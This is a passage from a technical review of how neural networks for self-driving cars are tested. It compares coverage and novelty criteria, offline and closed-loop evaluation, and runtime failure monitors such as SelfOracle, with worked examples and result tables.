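| Everyday images, second run | 15.54 | 14.85 | 15.74 |
| Driving, longer training | 18.11 | 18.11 | 18.87 |

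Selecting images by rarity was worse than random selection in all four main runs and level with it after longer training. In a direct comparison on the driving images, the rarest images contained more errors than those chosen by predicted error (about 86 per image compared with 83), but training on them gave a lower mAP. An image can contain many errors that retraining does not fix or that hardly affect the score.

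The predicted-error method is not clearly better than random selection either, since it did worse in one run and only slightly better in another. It also needs 1,500 extra labelled images to learn to predict errors, and the percentages don't include them. On the driving data, that is almost half of one 5% batch. Random selection might have closed some of the gap with the same extra labels.

Neuron coverage has not helped in object detection either. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) altered images of crowds and collected those on which a detector's precision fell sharply. In some runs, they kept an altered image only if it also had higher coverage than the original. Retraining on the collected images improved robustness, with average relative gains in mAP of 26% to 64% depending on the type of alteration, but they found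 no evidence that requiring higher coverage improved the result.

### Missed vehicles and small objects

The Hyundai procedure calculates vehicle surprise from the pixels that the model labels as vehicles. If the model completely misses the only vehicle in an image, there are no such pixels, so the image has no vehicle surprise score. Its vehicle IoU is 0, the worst possible value, but the image cannot contribute to the correlation between vehicle surprise and IoU, and a tester who ranks images by vehicle surprise will not find it.

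The missed vehicle may still raise the surprise of another class, though probably not by much. Suppose the model labels 50,000 pixels as road, and 500 of them belong to a motorcycle. A sample of 1,000 of these pixels will contain about ten from the motorcycle. If those ten have a surprise of 12 and the others average 4, the average for road rises only from 4 to 4.08. And if the model labeled the motorcycle as road because the two had similar features, even those ten may have low surprise.

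Averaging can hide a small object even if the model partly detects it. For example, an image might contain a lorry of 9,900 pixels and a distant car of 100 pixels, and the model might label the whole lorry correctly but only 20 pixels of the car. About two of the 1,000 sampled vehicle pixels will then come from the car, so its surprise hardly affects the average. The IoU is still 9,920/10,000, or 0.992, so surprise and IoU can agree perfectly even though the model has almost missed the car.

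Kim and colleagues call the averaging a simplification and suggest using the distribution of pixel scores in future work. Their tool shows surprise as a heat map over the video, so an engineer can spot a small bright patch that doesn't show up in the average. A tester could rank images automatically by the highest average within any small area instead of the average over the whole class.

Scoring each connected region separately would also stop a lorry's score from masking a car's. *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (2019) uses simple statistical models to estimate the IoU of each predicted region and decide whether it matches anything real. LidarMetaSeg (*False Positive Detection and Prediction Quality Estimation for LiDAR Point Cloud Segmentation*, 2021) does the same for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. It projects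 the measured points onto an image and estimates the quality of each region of the image. But a completely missed object has no predicted region, just as it has no predicted box in Nakaya and colleagues' method.

### Predicting that something is missing

One way around this is to train a second model to predict, from features of the whole frame, whether the detector has missed anything. Keser and Knoll (2026) did this for cameras in *LFA*. They ran a detector on labelled images and marked a frame as an error if at least one real object had no matching box. They chose this rule because an average score over classes can hide a single missed object. Their second model learned to predict these errors from features in four parts of the detector, each averaged over the image.

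On KITTI, a set of German road images, the AUC was 0.91 for one detector and 0.84 for another. On the larger and more varied BDD100K, it was 0.80 and 0.72. A similar model that used only the detector's confidence scores reached 0.80 and 0.70, so the internal features added very little on this harder dataset. One reason may be that averaging the features over the image dilutes the signal from small objects, as it does in the Hyundai score.

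In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) compared a distance score with trained models on lidar data from the nuScenes driving dataset. They looked for road users that the detector missed in a corridor extending up to 50 metres ahead of the car. The detector missed at least one road user in 918 of the 6,019 test frames. For each feature channel, they recorded the mean, spread, maximum and two percentiles, so that a strong response in one small area could still show up.

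| Method | AUC | False alarms when catching 95% of the error frames |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's highest confidence score, inverted | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Distance to training frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| Trained model, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| Trained model, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

The distance score is the closest of these to surprise. It averages the squared distance to the 50 nearest training frames on which the detector made no error. It does better than chance, but a model trained on labelled failures does better still, and using a sequence of frames helps a little more. The confidence score does worse than chance, probably because frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects, which makes them more likely to include one that the detector detects with high confidence.

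Yatbaz and colleagues designed their model to raise an alarm while the car is driving, but it could also reduce labelling. To catch 95% of the error frames, a tester using the model would have to examine about 4,740 of the 6,019 frames, or 79%, compared with 89% using the distance score and 95% using random selection. The saving is larger if the tester needs to find only half of the error frames. The four-frame model would then flag about 1,680 frames, and 27% of them would contain a missed object, compared with 15% of all frames.

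Training these models requires labelled failures, whereas measuring surprise requires only the training data of the network under test. The trained models may also miss kinds of failure absent from their own training set. *TRIM* covers one detector and one dataset, and the failures in it are missed objects of familiar types, such as cars and pedestrians. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) proposes a benchmark for unfamiliar types, made from the nuScenes objects that the official detection task leaves out.

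Combining sensors creates another kind of unfamiliar input. A camera image of an empty road is ordinary, and so is a lidar scan with a parked van in it, but the two should not occur together. Separate surprise scores for the camera and the lidar could both be low, so the trace would have to include features from both to detect the mismatch. *MultiTest* (2024) instead inserts objects into camera and lidar data together, using a fitness score to guide the search, and was tried on five perception systems. Because the tester knows where each inserted object is, they can tell when a system misses one without needing human labels.

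## Measuring novelty from the input itself

Surprise scores come from the network under test, so they can change every time engineers retrain it, and they may not reflect anything in the image that the network has learned to ignore. Measuring novelty from the image itself avoids both problems. Comparing raw pixels works poorly, because shifting a road scene by a few pixels changes many of the values but hardly changes the scene. Most methods therefore use a separate model to summarise each image in a few numbers.

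### Counting combinations of features

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, or features, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and also pushes each feature towards a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The procedure is as follows:

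1. Train a VAE on the images that trained the network under test.
2. Drop features that hardly vary between images, because they carry almost no information.
3. Reject any test image that a separate detector places outside the distribution of the training images.
4. Encode the remaining images, and reject any whose features fall outside the region that should contain a chosen share of all images, such as 99.99%.
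5. Cut each feature into intervals that should each contain the same share of images.
6. Count the combinations of intervals that the images reach, taking $t$ features at a time, and divide by the number of possible combinations.

The detector in step 3 trains the encoder a little further on the single test image. If the VAE then fits the image much better than before, the image was probably unfamiliar.

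With $k$ features and $m$ intervals per feature, there are

$$\binom{k}{t}\,m^{t}$$

combinations, minus any that lie wholly outside the region in step 4. Suppose a VAE summarises road images in three features, which happen to follow the bend of the road, the brightness and the amount of traffic. The tester cuts each feature into four intervals and counts pairs. There are three ways to choose two features, each with 4 × 4 pairs of intervals, so the total is 3 × 16 = 48. All 48 are possible here.

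| Image | Bend (1 = sharp left) | Brightness (1 = dark) | Traffic (1 = empty) | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp left bend at dusk, empty | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Sharp left bend at dusk, some traffic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Gentle right bend in sunshine, empty | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The second image repeats the pair of a sharp left bend and dusk, so it adds only two pairs. Together the images reach 8 of the 48 pairs, or 17%. Counting single intervals would give 6 of 12, or 50%, and counting all three features at once would give 3 of 64, or 5%. Each image reaches three pairs, so full pair coverage needs at least 16 images.

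Real VAE features have no names and often mix several properties of the scene. The decoder can still turn a missing combination into an image, which shows the tester what to look for. In a small demonstration with pictures of simple shapes, three test images reached 11 of 20 single intervals. Dola and colleagues used the decoder to make two more images that reached the other nine.

A weakness for driving is that the VAE learns to rebuild the whole picture, regardless of what matters for steering. Its few features may describe the sky and the road surface but leave out a distant cyclist. Shrinking the images makes this worse. For ImageNet, Dola and colleagues trained the VAE on images of 32 by 32 pixels, although the classifiers they tested used 224 by 224, so a detail seven pixels wide shrank to a single pixel.

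### Does the score follow variety and faults?

The simple shapes also provided the best test of whether the score measures variety, because the images come with known values for shape, size, rotation and position. In one comparison, coverage was 60.6% on images with two of the six sizes. Adding about 12,000 images of a third size raised it to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 more images of the first two sizes raised it only to 63.2%. The more varied addition raised coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons. It did not do so reliably for rotation, probably because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

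The evidence on faults is much weaker. Dola and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of images that a classifier got wrong. However, they built each test set in a series by adding images to the previous one, so almost any monotonic criterion would score close to 1.

They also compared input distribution coverage with neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, neuron boundary coverage, strong neuron activation coverage and two kinds of surprise coverage. They started with the full test sets of digits, clothing and small photographs, then added up to 1,000 images at a time from DeepXplore, DeepTest and a third generator, excluding any that the detector rejected. Input distribution coverage rose by less than 1% in 5 of 25 cases, compared with 19 for strong neuron activation coverage and 8 for distance-based surprise coverage. It was statistically more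 sensitive than the other four criteria but not clearly more sensitive than these two.

Like Kim and colleagues' experiment on Dave-2, this one had no control that added ordinary images. A larger rise in coverage also does not show that the added images reveal more faults. The settings also favoured the new criterion, because Dola and colleagues chose 20 intervals per feature so that the ordinary test sets would leave at least 20% of the combinations uncovered.

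A comparison with mutants suggests that a less varied test set can detect just as many faults. Using only the test digits that lean to the left cut coverage from 59% to 36%, but these digits still killed every mutant that the full test set killed. The omitted digits might still be needed to find other faults.

The detector takes nearly all the computing time. For 10,000 digits it needed 8,216 seconds, while the other steps took a few seconds with the simplest VAE. A faster detector cut the total for small photographs from 11,047 seconds to 893, but it relies on a classifier's class probabilities, which a steering model does not output. None of these experiments used driving images.

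### A related criterion on steering models

Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, did test steering models. Their criterion, manifold combination coverage, also divides each feature of a VAE into intervals, but it counts combinations of intervals across all the features at once and does not reject unfamiliar images. With seven features and six intervals each, there are $6^7$, or 279,936, combinations. Each image covers exactly one, so 10,000 images can cover at most 3.6%. Dola and colleagues object that the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. For one of their VAEs, it would be around $10^{81}$.

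For the steering experiment, Byun and colleagues trained three networks of standard designs on 27,046 Udacity images. They then went through 55,262 images from a different set of recordings in random order and kept an image only if it raised coverage, up to a set maximum. The table shows the percentage of selected images that revealed a failure.

| Selection method | LeNet | Network-in-Network | ResNet-32 |
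|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.0 | 17.4 | 17.1 |
| Manifold coverage, five intervals | 34.5 | 50.0 | 30.9 |
| Manifold coverage, six intervals | 46.7 | 65.0 | 40.0 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 20.4 | 35.4 | 15.5 |
| k-multisection coverage, best setting | 19.9 | 32.0 | 35.0 |
| Dropout uncertainty, no coverage | 65.6 | 78.3 | 55.7 |

This is some of the best evidence for any coverage criterion on steering. The images are real recordings, and manifold coverage with six intervals found failures more than twice as often as random selection. The comparison with neuron-based criteria is less certain, because some criteria ran out of images that raised coverage and the published percentages seem to count the places left unfilled as images without failures. Byun and colleagues also do not state how large a steering error had to be to count as a failure.

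The advantage probably depends on the difference between the two sets of recordings, since unfamiliar scenes were common in the test images and selecting for variety would pick them out. On digits, manifold coverage found fewer failures than random selection (about 7% compared with 11%), and on small photographs the two did about equally well.

Dropout uncertainty found the most failures on all three steering models, and adding any coverage criterion to it lowered the rate at which it found them. However, manifold coverage gave a better mix of steering angles. It scored 0.76 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 for random selection, on a scale where 1 means the selected images have the same distribution of angles as the training set.

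Finding more failures did not lead to better retraining. The LeNet model had a mean absolute error of 0.083 after retraining on 1,000 images selected using manifold coverage (six intervals), and 0.068 with the best k-multisection setting. For Network-in-Network, the choice of criterion made no difference. Many of the failures may have had a common cause that a few examples were enough to correct.

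### Variety across a whole test set

Another option is to measure how much the test images differ from one another, without using the training data at all. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, which found that neuron-based criteria were poor indicators of faults, obtained its best results with a measure called geometric diversity. A separate network first turns each image into a feature vector. If these vectors form the rows of a matrix $V$, the score is

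$$G=\det\!\left(VV^{\mathsf T}\right).$$

The determinant is the squared volume that the vectors span. Two images with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1. Replacing the second vector with (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to the first, lowers the score to 0.36, and two identical images score 0. According to *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, this measure correlated with fault detection far more strongly than the coverage criteria did, on four image datasets and five models. But like NeuraL Coverage, it has no fixed maximum, and it is zero when there are more images than features.

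A varied set of images may still contain none that are difficult for the model. *DeepGD* (2023) therefore searches for test sets with both high geometric diversity and high model uncertainty. It found more faults than nine existing selection methods and gave better results in retraining. Both studies tested image classifiers, not steering models.

Latent space class dispersion is a more recent measure of a whole test set. Unlike the other methods, it reads the activations of the network under test, and it also needs labels. Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, define it as

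$$\mathrm{LSCD}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{x\in S_i}\|a(x)-c_i\|,$$

where $N$ is the number of classes, $S_i$ the test images of class $i$, $a(x)$ an image's trace in the last layer before softmax, and $c_i$ the mean trace of the training images in that class. A high score means that the test images lie far from the centres of their classes.

Vekariya and colleagues tested the new criterion on digits, house numbers and German traffic signs, using 129 mutants. They measured its correlation with the mutation score, here the share of images on which a mutant and the original network disagree. The correlation averaged 0.87, compared with 0.25 for distance-based surprise coverage. The study used neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage and neuron boundary coverage only to help generate difficult images, so it does not compare their scores with those of the new criterion.

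The correlation runs across mutants, so it mainly shows that damaged networks scatter their traces more widely, and it is weaker evidence about test sets than it seems. Accuracy correlated even more strongly with the mutation score (-0.95), and anyone who has the labels can calculate it immediately. The traffic signs are relevant to driving, but the task is to classify them, not to steer. The formula would also have to change for steering, because it needs a centre for each class.

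### DeepRoad's two uses of snow

*DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applied measures of this kind to steering. It generated snowy and rainy scenes to test steering models and introduced a filter that rejects images too unlike the training data.

The generator is trained on sunny Udacity frames and YouTube videos of heavy snow or hard rain, and does not need pictures of the same road in both kinds of weather. Each kind of weather has an encoder, which converts images into a shared list of features, and a decoder, which turns the features back into an image. Encoding a sunny frame and using the snow decoder therefore produces a snowy version. During training, another network is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, and converting a frame to snow and back must restore the original.

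DeepRoad reports an inconsistency if the model's steering angle on the generated image differs from its angle on the original by more than a set limit. The table shows how many inconsistencies it found.

| Model | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

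Autumn's count in rain is the same at both limits, so every reported image changed its output by more than 40 degrees. This looks more like one general failure than thousands of separate faults. Autumn calculates the motion between frames before it steers, and small differences between separately generated frames could have disrupted that step. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may remove trees or cars, and leave readers to judge the image quality from examples.

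The filter uses VGGNet, a network trained on ordinary photographs, to extract content and texture features from each image. It reduces these features to three numbers per image and measures the average distance to the 100 nearest of 600 randomly chosen training images. With a distance limit of 2.5, it rejected all the rainy frames, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones.

The filter would be hard to use in a car because it rejects a fifth of ordinary sunny frames. It also processes test images in batches of 600, which take 25 seconds to record at 24 frames a second. Differences between cameras may partly explain the separation between weather types, because the sunny test frames came from Udacity, like the training images, while the rain and snow frames came from YouTube.

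DeepRoad tests a driving model on generated images of snowy roads because the model has not seen snow, but DeepRoad's input filter treats such images as invalid for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues ran the filter only on real frames, so they do not report how many of their generated tests it would reject.

Input distribution coverage has the same problem because it rejects unfamiliar images before measuring coverage. In Dola and colleagues' experiments, its detector rejected most of the digit and clothing images that DeepTest had brightened or darkened, even though changes in brightness are common on the road.

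### Telling a hard test from an invalid one

A tester can set the limit using examples of invalid images. For digits, Dola and colleagues used examples such as clothing, photographs, noise and blank images. A limit that separates digits from shirts may still misclassify a badly smudged digit. For driving, the tester would have to decide whether snowy roads belong among the invalid examples, which is what the detector was supposed to determine.

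SelfOracle measures how badly a variational autoencoder rebuilds an image, and rejects the image if the error is too high. Vekariya and colleagues used it to check their generated images, and it accepted 99.56% of them. But they had set it to reject only 0.01% of ordinary images, so it would catch only extreme cases. The high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that people would recognise the images.

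Another way to keep tests realistic is to generate them from a VAE's features. Byun (2022) proposes this in *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems* as an alternative to artificially changing pixels, arguing that such changes can take an image outside the conditions in which a network is meant to work. The method should produce fewer impossible images, but a VAE trained only on sunny roads is unlikely to produce a convincing image of a snowy one.

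People can judge whether an input is valid without measuring its distance from the training data. Riccio (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, calls an input valid if it is recognisable as part of the input domain, so a snowy road can be valid even if it is unfamiliar. The study covered five test generators and three classification tasks, with 220 human assessors. Automated validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people in 78% of cases. A validator that accepted every image would also have agreed with people often if they considered most of the images valid.

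Riccio also found that a valid image does not always keep its expected label, and that the validators performed worse on visually complex datasets. Both findings matter for driving because scenes are complex and a recognisable road may still need a different steering angle from the expected one. Baresi et al. and Leonhard et al. came closer to this problem by asking people about the shape of the road or what the driver should do.

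A recognisable scene with a clear correct steering angle may still lie outside the conditions in which the car is meant to drive. If the car is meant to handle snow, an image of a snowy road tests its steering. Otherwise, the image tests whether the system refuses to drive, and the 15% of snowy frames that DeepRoad's filter let through are the failures to investigate.

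## From single images to a car that drives

Most of the experiments so far tested models offline, on recorded or generated images. In closed-loop testing, the model drives a car in a simulator or on a road, so each steering command changes the next image. A criterion that finds images with large steering errors helps road safety only if such errors make cars leave their lanes.

### How a small bias takes a car out of its lane

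Suppose a model steers 0.5 degrees too far left on every frame of a straight road. A car with its axles $L$ metres apart and its front wheels turned by an angle $\delta$ follows a circle of radius $R=L/\tan\delta$. After $t$ seconds at speed $v$, it has drifted sideways by about

$$y=\frac{(vt)^2}{2R}.$$

With $L$ = 2.7 metres, the radius is 309 metres. At 10 metres per second, the car drifts 0.16 metres in the first second, 0.65 metres in two seconds and 1.45 metres in three. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane crosses the line after about 2.3 seconds.

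A second model, running at 20 frames a second, is off by 5 degrees on every frame, alternating between left and right. Each error turns the car by just under one degree and the next turns it back, so after three seconds the car has drifted only about 0.24 metres. The second model's mean absolute error is ten times the first model's, and its mean squared error is a hundred times as large. Ranking the two by offline error would therefore favour the first model, even though it leaves the lane.

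Both calculations assume that the model ignores the car's position. A real steering model gets camera images that show when the car is off centre, and it may steer back. If the first model corrected by one degree for every metre off centre, and also straightened the car, the car would settle half a metre to the left, where the correction cancels the bias. With a correction of a quarter of a degree per metre, it would settle two metres to the left, outside the lane. Recordings of careful human driving contain few off-centre views, so a model's error on these recordings measures its bias but reveals very little about its correction.

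### Does offline error predict driving?

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 steering models in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They varied the amount of training data (0.2 to 80 hours), the cameras, the network depth and the training method. At several stages of training, each model attempted 25 trips in a town absent from its training data. The table shows the absolute correlation between the share of completed trips and different offline measures.

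| Offline measure | Recorded images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Mean squared error | Front camera, with disturbed steering | 0.54 |
| Mean squared error | Three cameras | 0.77 |
| Mean absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Share of frames with the wrong choice of left, straight or right | Front camera | 0.65 |

The two extra cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so they recorded roughly the view from a car that has turned away from its path. Errors on these images show whether the model steers back, which probably explains why the correlation almost doubled. Adding up errors over consecutive frames, which should expose a constant bias, predicted driving no better than the plain absolute error.

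The exact correlations are less certain than they look because, for each measure, Codevilla and colleagues left out the half of the models that scored worst on it. This narrows the range of errors, which tends to lower a correlation, and means the measures were compared on different sets of models.

In their closest comparison, two models had similar offline errors, but one completed most trips while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. On a straight road, a model may correct a large error over the next few frames, but at a junction a brief error can cause a crash.

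Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared offline and closed-loop test results for each scenario. They ran three models from the Udacity challenge (Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda) through 90 scenarios in PreScan, a commercial simulator. A model failed the offline test if its average steering error was at least 2.5 degrees on images from a drive along the correct path. It failed the closed-loop test if it strayed about a metre or more from the lane centre.

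| Model | Passed both | Failed only when driving | Failed only offline | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

Offline testing missed 150 of the 224 closed-loop driving failures. It reported failures in 76 scenarios, and the model also failed at driving in 74 of them. But the models failed at driving in 83% of all scenarios, so even random warnings would usually have been right.

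The 2.5-degree limit is also lenient. Ul Haq and colleagues chose it as the error that moves a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. Their figures fit a car that travels in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course. If the front wheels stayed 2.5 degrees off, the car in the drift example would move about four metres sideways in that time. A stricter limit would have caught more failures offline, although Ul Haq and colleagues report that many disagreements remain when they halve it. In one scenario, the error was below one degree on every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres.

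They also looked for conditions, such as road type or weather, in which the cheaper offline test could replace driving. Their best rule for predicting that the two tests would agree was right only 71% of the time.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, dispute this account. They replicated an earlier version of the study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which had 50 scenarios, and raised two main objections to its comparison. First, averaging the error over a whole drive hides large errors just before the car leaves the road. Second, the correct steering angles came from the simulator's autopilot, which followed a different path from the model, so the images were different too.

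In the replication, Stocco and colleagues used only images from the three seconds before each failure, and took the correct steering angle for each image from the most similar training image. Offline and closed-loop results then largely agreed, both in a simulator and on a small physical car.

The two findings are compatible. The replication used images from the model's own drive, so a tester has to let the model fail before knowing which three seconds to examine. The replication shows that steering errors grow before a failure, but not that a recording made in advance would reveal them. The comparison was also fairly easy, because every failing drive had images corrupted by effects such as blur or fog, and every safe drive had clean ones.

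### Current end-to-end benchmarks

For end-to-end systems that output a planned path, the traditional offline measure is the distance between that path and the one a human driver took. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared this distance with closed-loop driving scores for seven systems. A useful measure would have a strongly negative rank correlation with those scores, since a smaller distance should mean better driving. Wang and colleagues report -0.36, but the values they list give about -0.14. With seven systems, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

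They also cite an experiment in which a small network matched the best distance scores on the nuScenes dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration.

A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, scores the consequences of a path instead of its distance from the human one. It checks a planned path of four seconds against recorded traffic and calculates

$$\mathrm{PDMS}=\mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}+5\,\mathrm{EP}}{12}.$$

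NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. A violation of either can reduce the whole score to zero. TTC measures whether the car leaves enough time to avoid a collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so this is still an offline test.

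Wang and colleagues compared NAVSIM with Bench2Drive, in which systems drive 220 short routes in CARLA among traffic that reacts to them. Across eight systems, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90. This is much better than the distance measure, but eight systems is a small sample, and their driving scores range from 46 out of 100 (UniAD) to 89 (SparseDriveV2). Ranking systems this far apart is easier than choosing between two good ones.

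SafeDrive had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area, and came third on NAVSIM, but it came only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That is doubtful, because they also say that the Bench2Drive protocol behind these scores counts slow driving separately. Still, progress was the best single predictor of the driving score (0.83). Collision avoidance was the worst of those they compared (0.45), partly because almost all the systems scored above 98% on it.

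Offline scores may be more reliable for tracking a single design than for comparing different ones. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research in which offline error and closed-loop failures fell together as models of one family grew, but this relationship did not hold across different designs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that closed-loop scores have weaknesses too, since they depend on the simulator's physics, the software that turns a path into commands, and chance. It recommends at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with traffic that reacts.

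### From a simulator to a physical car

According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), researchers run most closed-loop tests of lane keeping in simulation because it is safer and cheaper. A simulated failure is useful evidence only if a physical car would fail too.

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a 1:16-scale electric car on an 11-metre indoor track with a simulated copy of both. They trained Dave-2, Chauffeur and Epoch separately for each environment, and all six models drove 50 laps without leaving the track. Steering angles did not differ significantly between the two environments, but the car's position in the lane did. The physical car followed a less smooth path and corrected its steering more often, perhaps because of noisier images and delays in the motors. A tester who compared only steering angles would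 have concluded that the simulator was an accurate substitute.

Stocco and colleagues then ran 642 one-lap tests with altered images, half of them on the physical car. They rated each failure by whether the car got back onto the track and how early it had left.

| Type of change | Pairs of runs | Equally severe | Worse on the physical car | Worse in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur, weather and similar effects | 285 | 58% | 27% | 15% |
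| Adversarial changes | 36 | 56% | 0% | 44% |

The simulator underestimated failures more often than it overestimated them for ordinary image problems, but the reverse was true for adversarial changes. Chauffeur is the clearest example, failing in 8 of 12 simulated attacks and in none on the physical car. Natural variation in real camera images may disrupt the carefully calculated pixel changes. This is another reason to be cautious about criteria supported by evidence from adversarial images.

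Some of the difference may come from the models rather than the environments, because the two models in each pair had the same design but were trained on different images. The tests also took place at about 5 km/h with no traffic, so the percentages may not apply to full-sized cars.

The model's uncertainty in simulation, measured with Monte Carlo dropout, helped to identify the results that would not transfer to the physical car. Of 86 setups in which the model had succeeded in simulation, 25 failed on the physical car. Running only the 42 setups with above-median uncertainty on the car would have found 21 of these failures. The four missed failures would all have been severe ones, in which the car could not return to the track.

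### SelfOracle: an alarm before the car leaves its lane

A novelty score can also warn a driver or trigger a safe stop while the car is moving. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built SelfOracle for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. Train an autoencoder, such as the VAE described earlier, to rebuild images from normal driving.
2. Measure how badly it rebuilds each of these images, using the mean squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.
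3. Fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive values, to these errors.
4. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate $\varepsilon$ and set the threshold at $\theta=F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$. Here $F$ gives the share of the fitted distribution below any value, so a share $\varepsilon$ of normal errors should lie above $\theta$.
5. While the car drives, average the errors of the last few frames, so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm.
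6. Raise an alarm if the average exceeds $\theta$.

For Dave-2's images, the fitted distribution had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives a mean error of about 0.038. The threshold is then about 0.056 for a 5% false-alarm rate and about 0.065 for a 1% rate. SelfOracle needs no examples of crashes and no access to the steering network.

Stocco and Calzana tested it on recordings of Dave-2, Chauffeur and Epoch driving in the Udacity simulator, first in normal sunshine and then with darkness, rain, snow or fog that gradually became stronger and weaker. They divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as a success only if it came in the window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

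| Monitor and setting | Failures detected | False alarms, normal driving | False alarms, altered conditions | Alarms followed by a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle with a VAE, 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| SelfOracle with a VAE, 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |
| DeepRoad's filter, 5% | 33% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 12% |

The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, which does not match these results. SelfOracle clearly did better than DeepRoad's filter, which Stocco and Calzana had to rebuild from its published description.

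A false-alarm rate of 4.6% per three-second window means roughly one false alarm a minute in ordinary driving, which few drivers would tolerate. The stricter setting would reduce this to one every 20 to 30 minutes, but the monitor would miss almost half the failures. The experiment doesn't show how many crashes the alarms would have prevented, because no driver or backup system took over.

SelfOracle may be detecting bad weather more than approaching failures. Its performance hardly fell when the alarm had to come about six seconds before the failure, and Stocco and Calzana suggest that this is because the tracks contained unusual conditions almost all the time. An unfamiliar scene makes a failure more likely, but in altered conditions the car drove on safely after most alarms.

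### Attention maps and uncertainty as monitors

A monitor that looks only at the image cannot detect faults in the steering network. ThirdEye instead uses attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the network's output. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares ThirdEye and SelfOracle with two uncertainty methods, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of separately trained networks.

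They used recordings containing 265 failures of Dave-2 models in the Udacity simulator. Some failures happened in moderate or extreme bad weather, and others happened in sunshine to mutants, which are versions of the model deliberately trained with faults. The table gives averages for warnings one, two and three seconds before a failure.

| Monitor | Failures detected | Correct alarms | Mutant failures detected |
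|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 93% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| Dropout, 32 runs per image | 92% | 37% | 95% |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 57% |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | 95% |

SelfOracle detected 95% of the failures in extreme weather but only 57% of those caused by mutant models, because a faulty model can fail on an ordinary sunny road. It detected 82% of the mutant failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead. By the last second, the car may already have been far enough off course for the view to look unusual.

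The ensemble of five was also the fastest, at 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. ThirdEye was about a hundred times slower than the ensembles because it calculates an attention map for every image.

Grewal and colleagues chose the best of 63 dropout settings and 30 ensembles using the same failures they report results for, so new failures would probably be harder to detect. The networks in the ensembles were also different from the models driving in the recordings. When a mutant drifted towards the edge of the road, the ensemble measured how much the outputs of several healthy networks differed on the mutant's camera images. The high detection rate therefore shows that an ensemble can recognise images that precede a failure, but not that a faulty network is uncertain about its own mistakes.

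The comparison did not include surprise. Mahalanobis-based surprise is fast enough to run in a car, and an engineer could set its threshold from normal driving, as with SelfOracle. But it is computed from the steering network's activations, so a fault in that network could also distort the score.

### Testing criteria on whole drives

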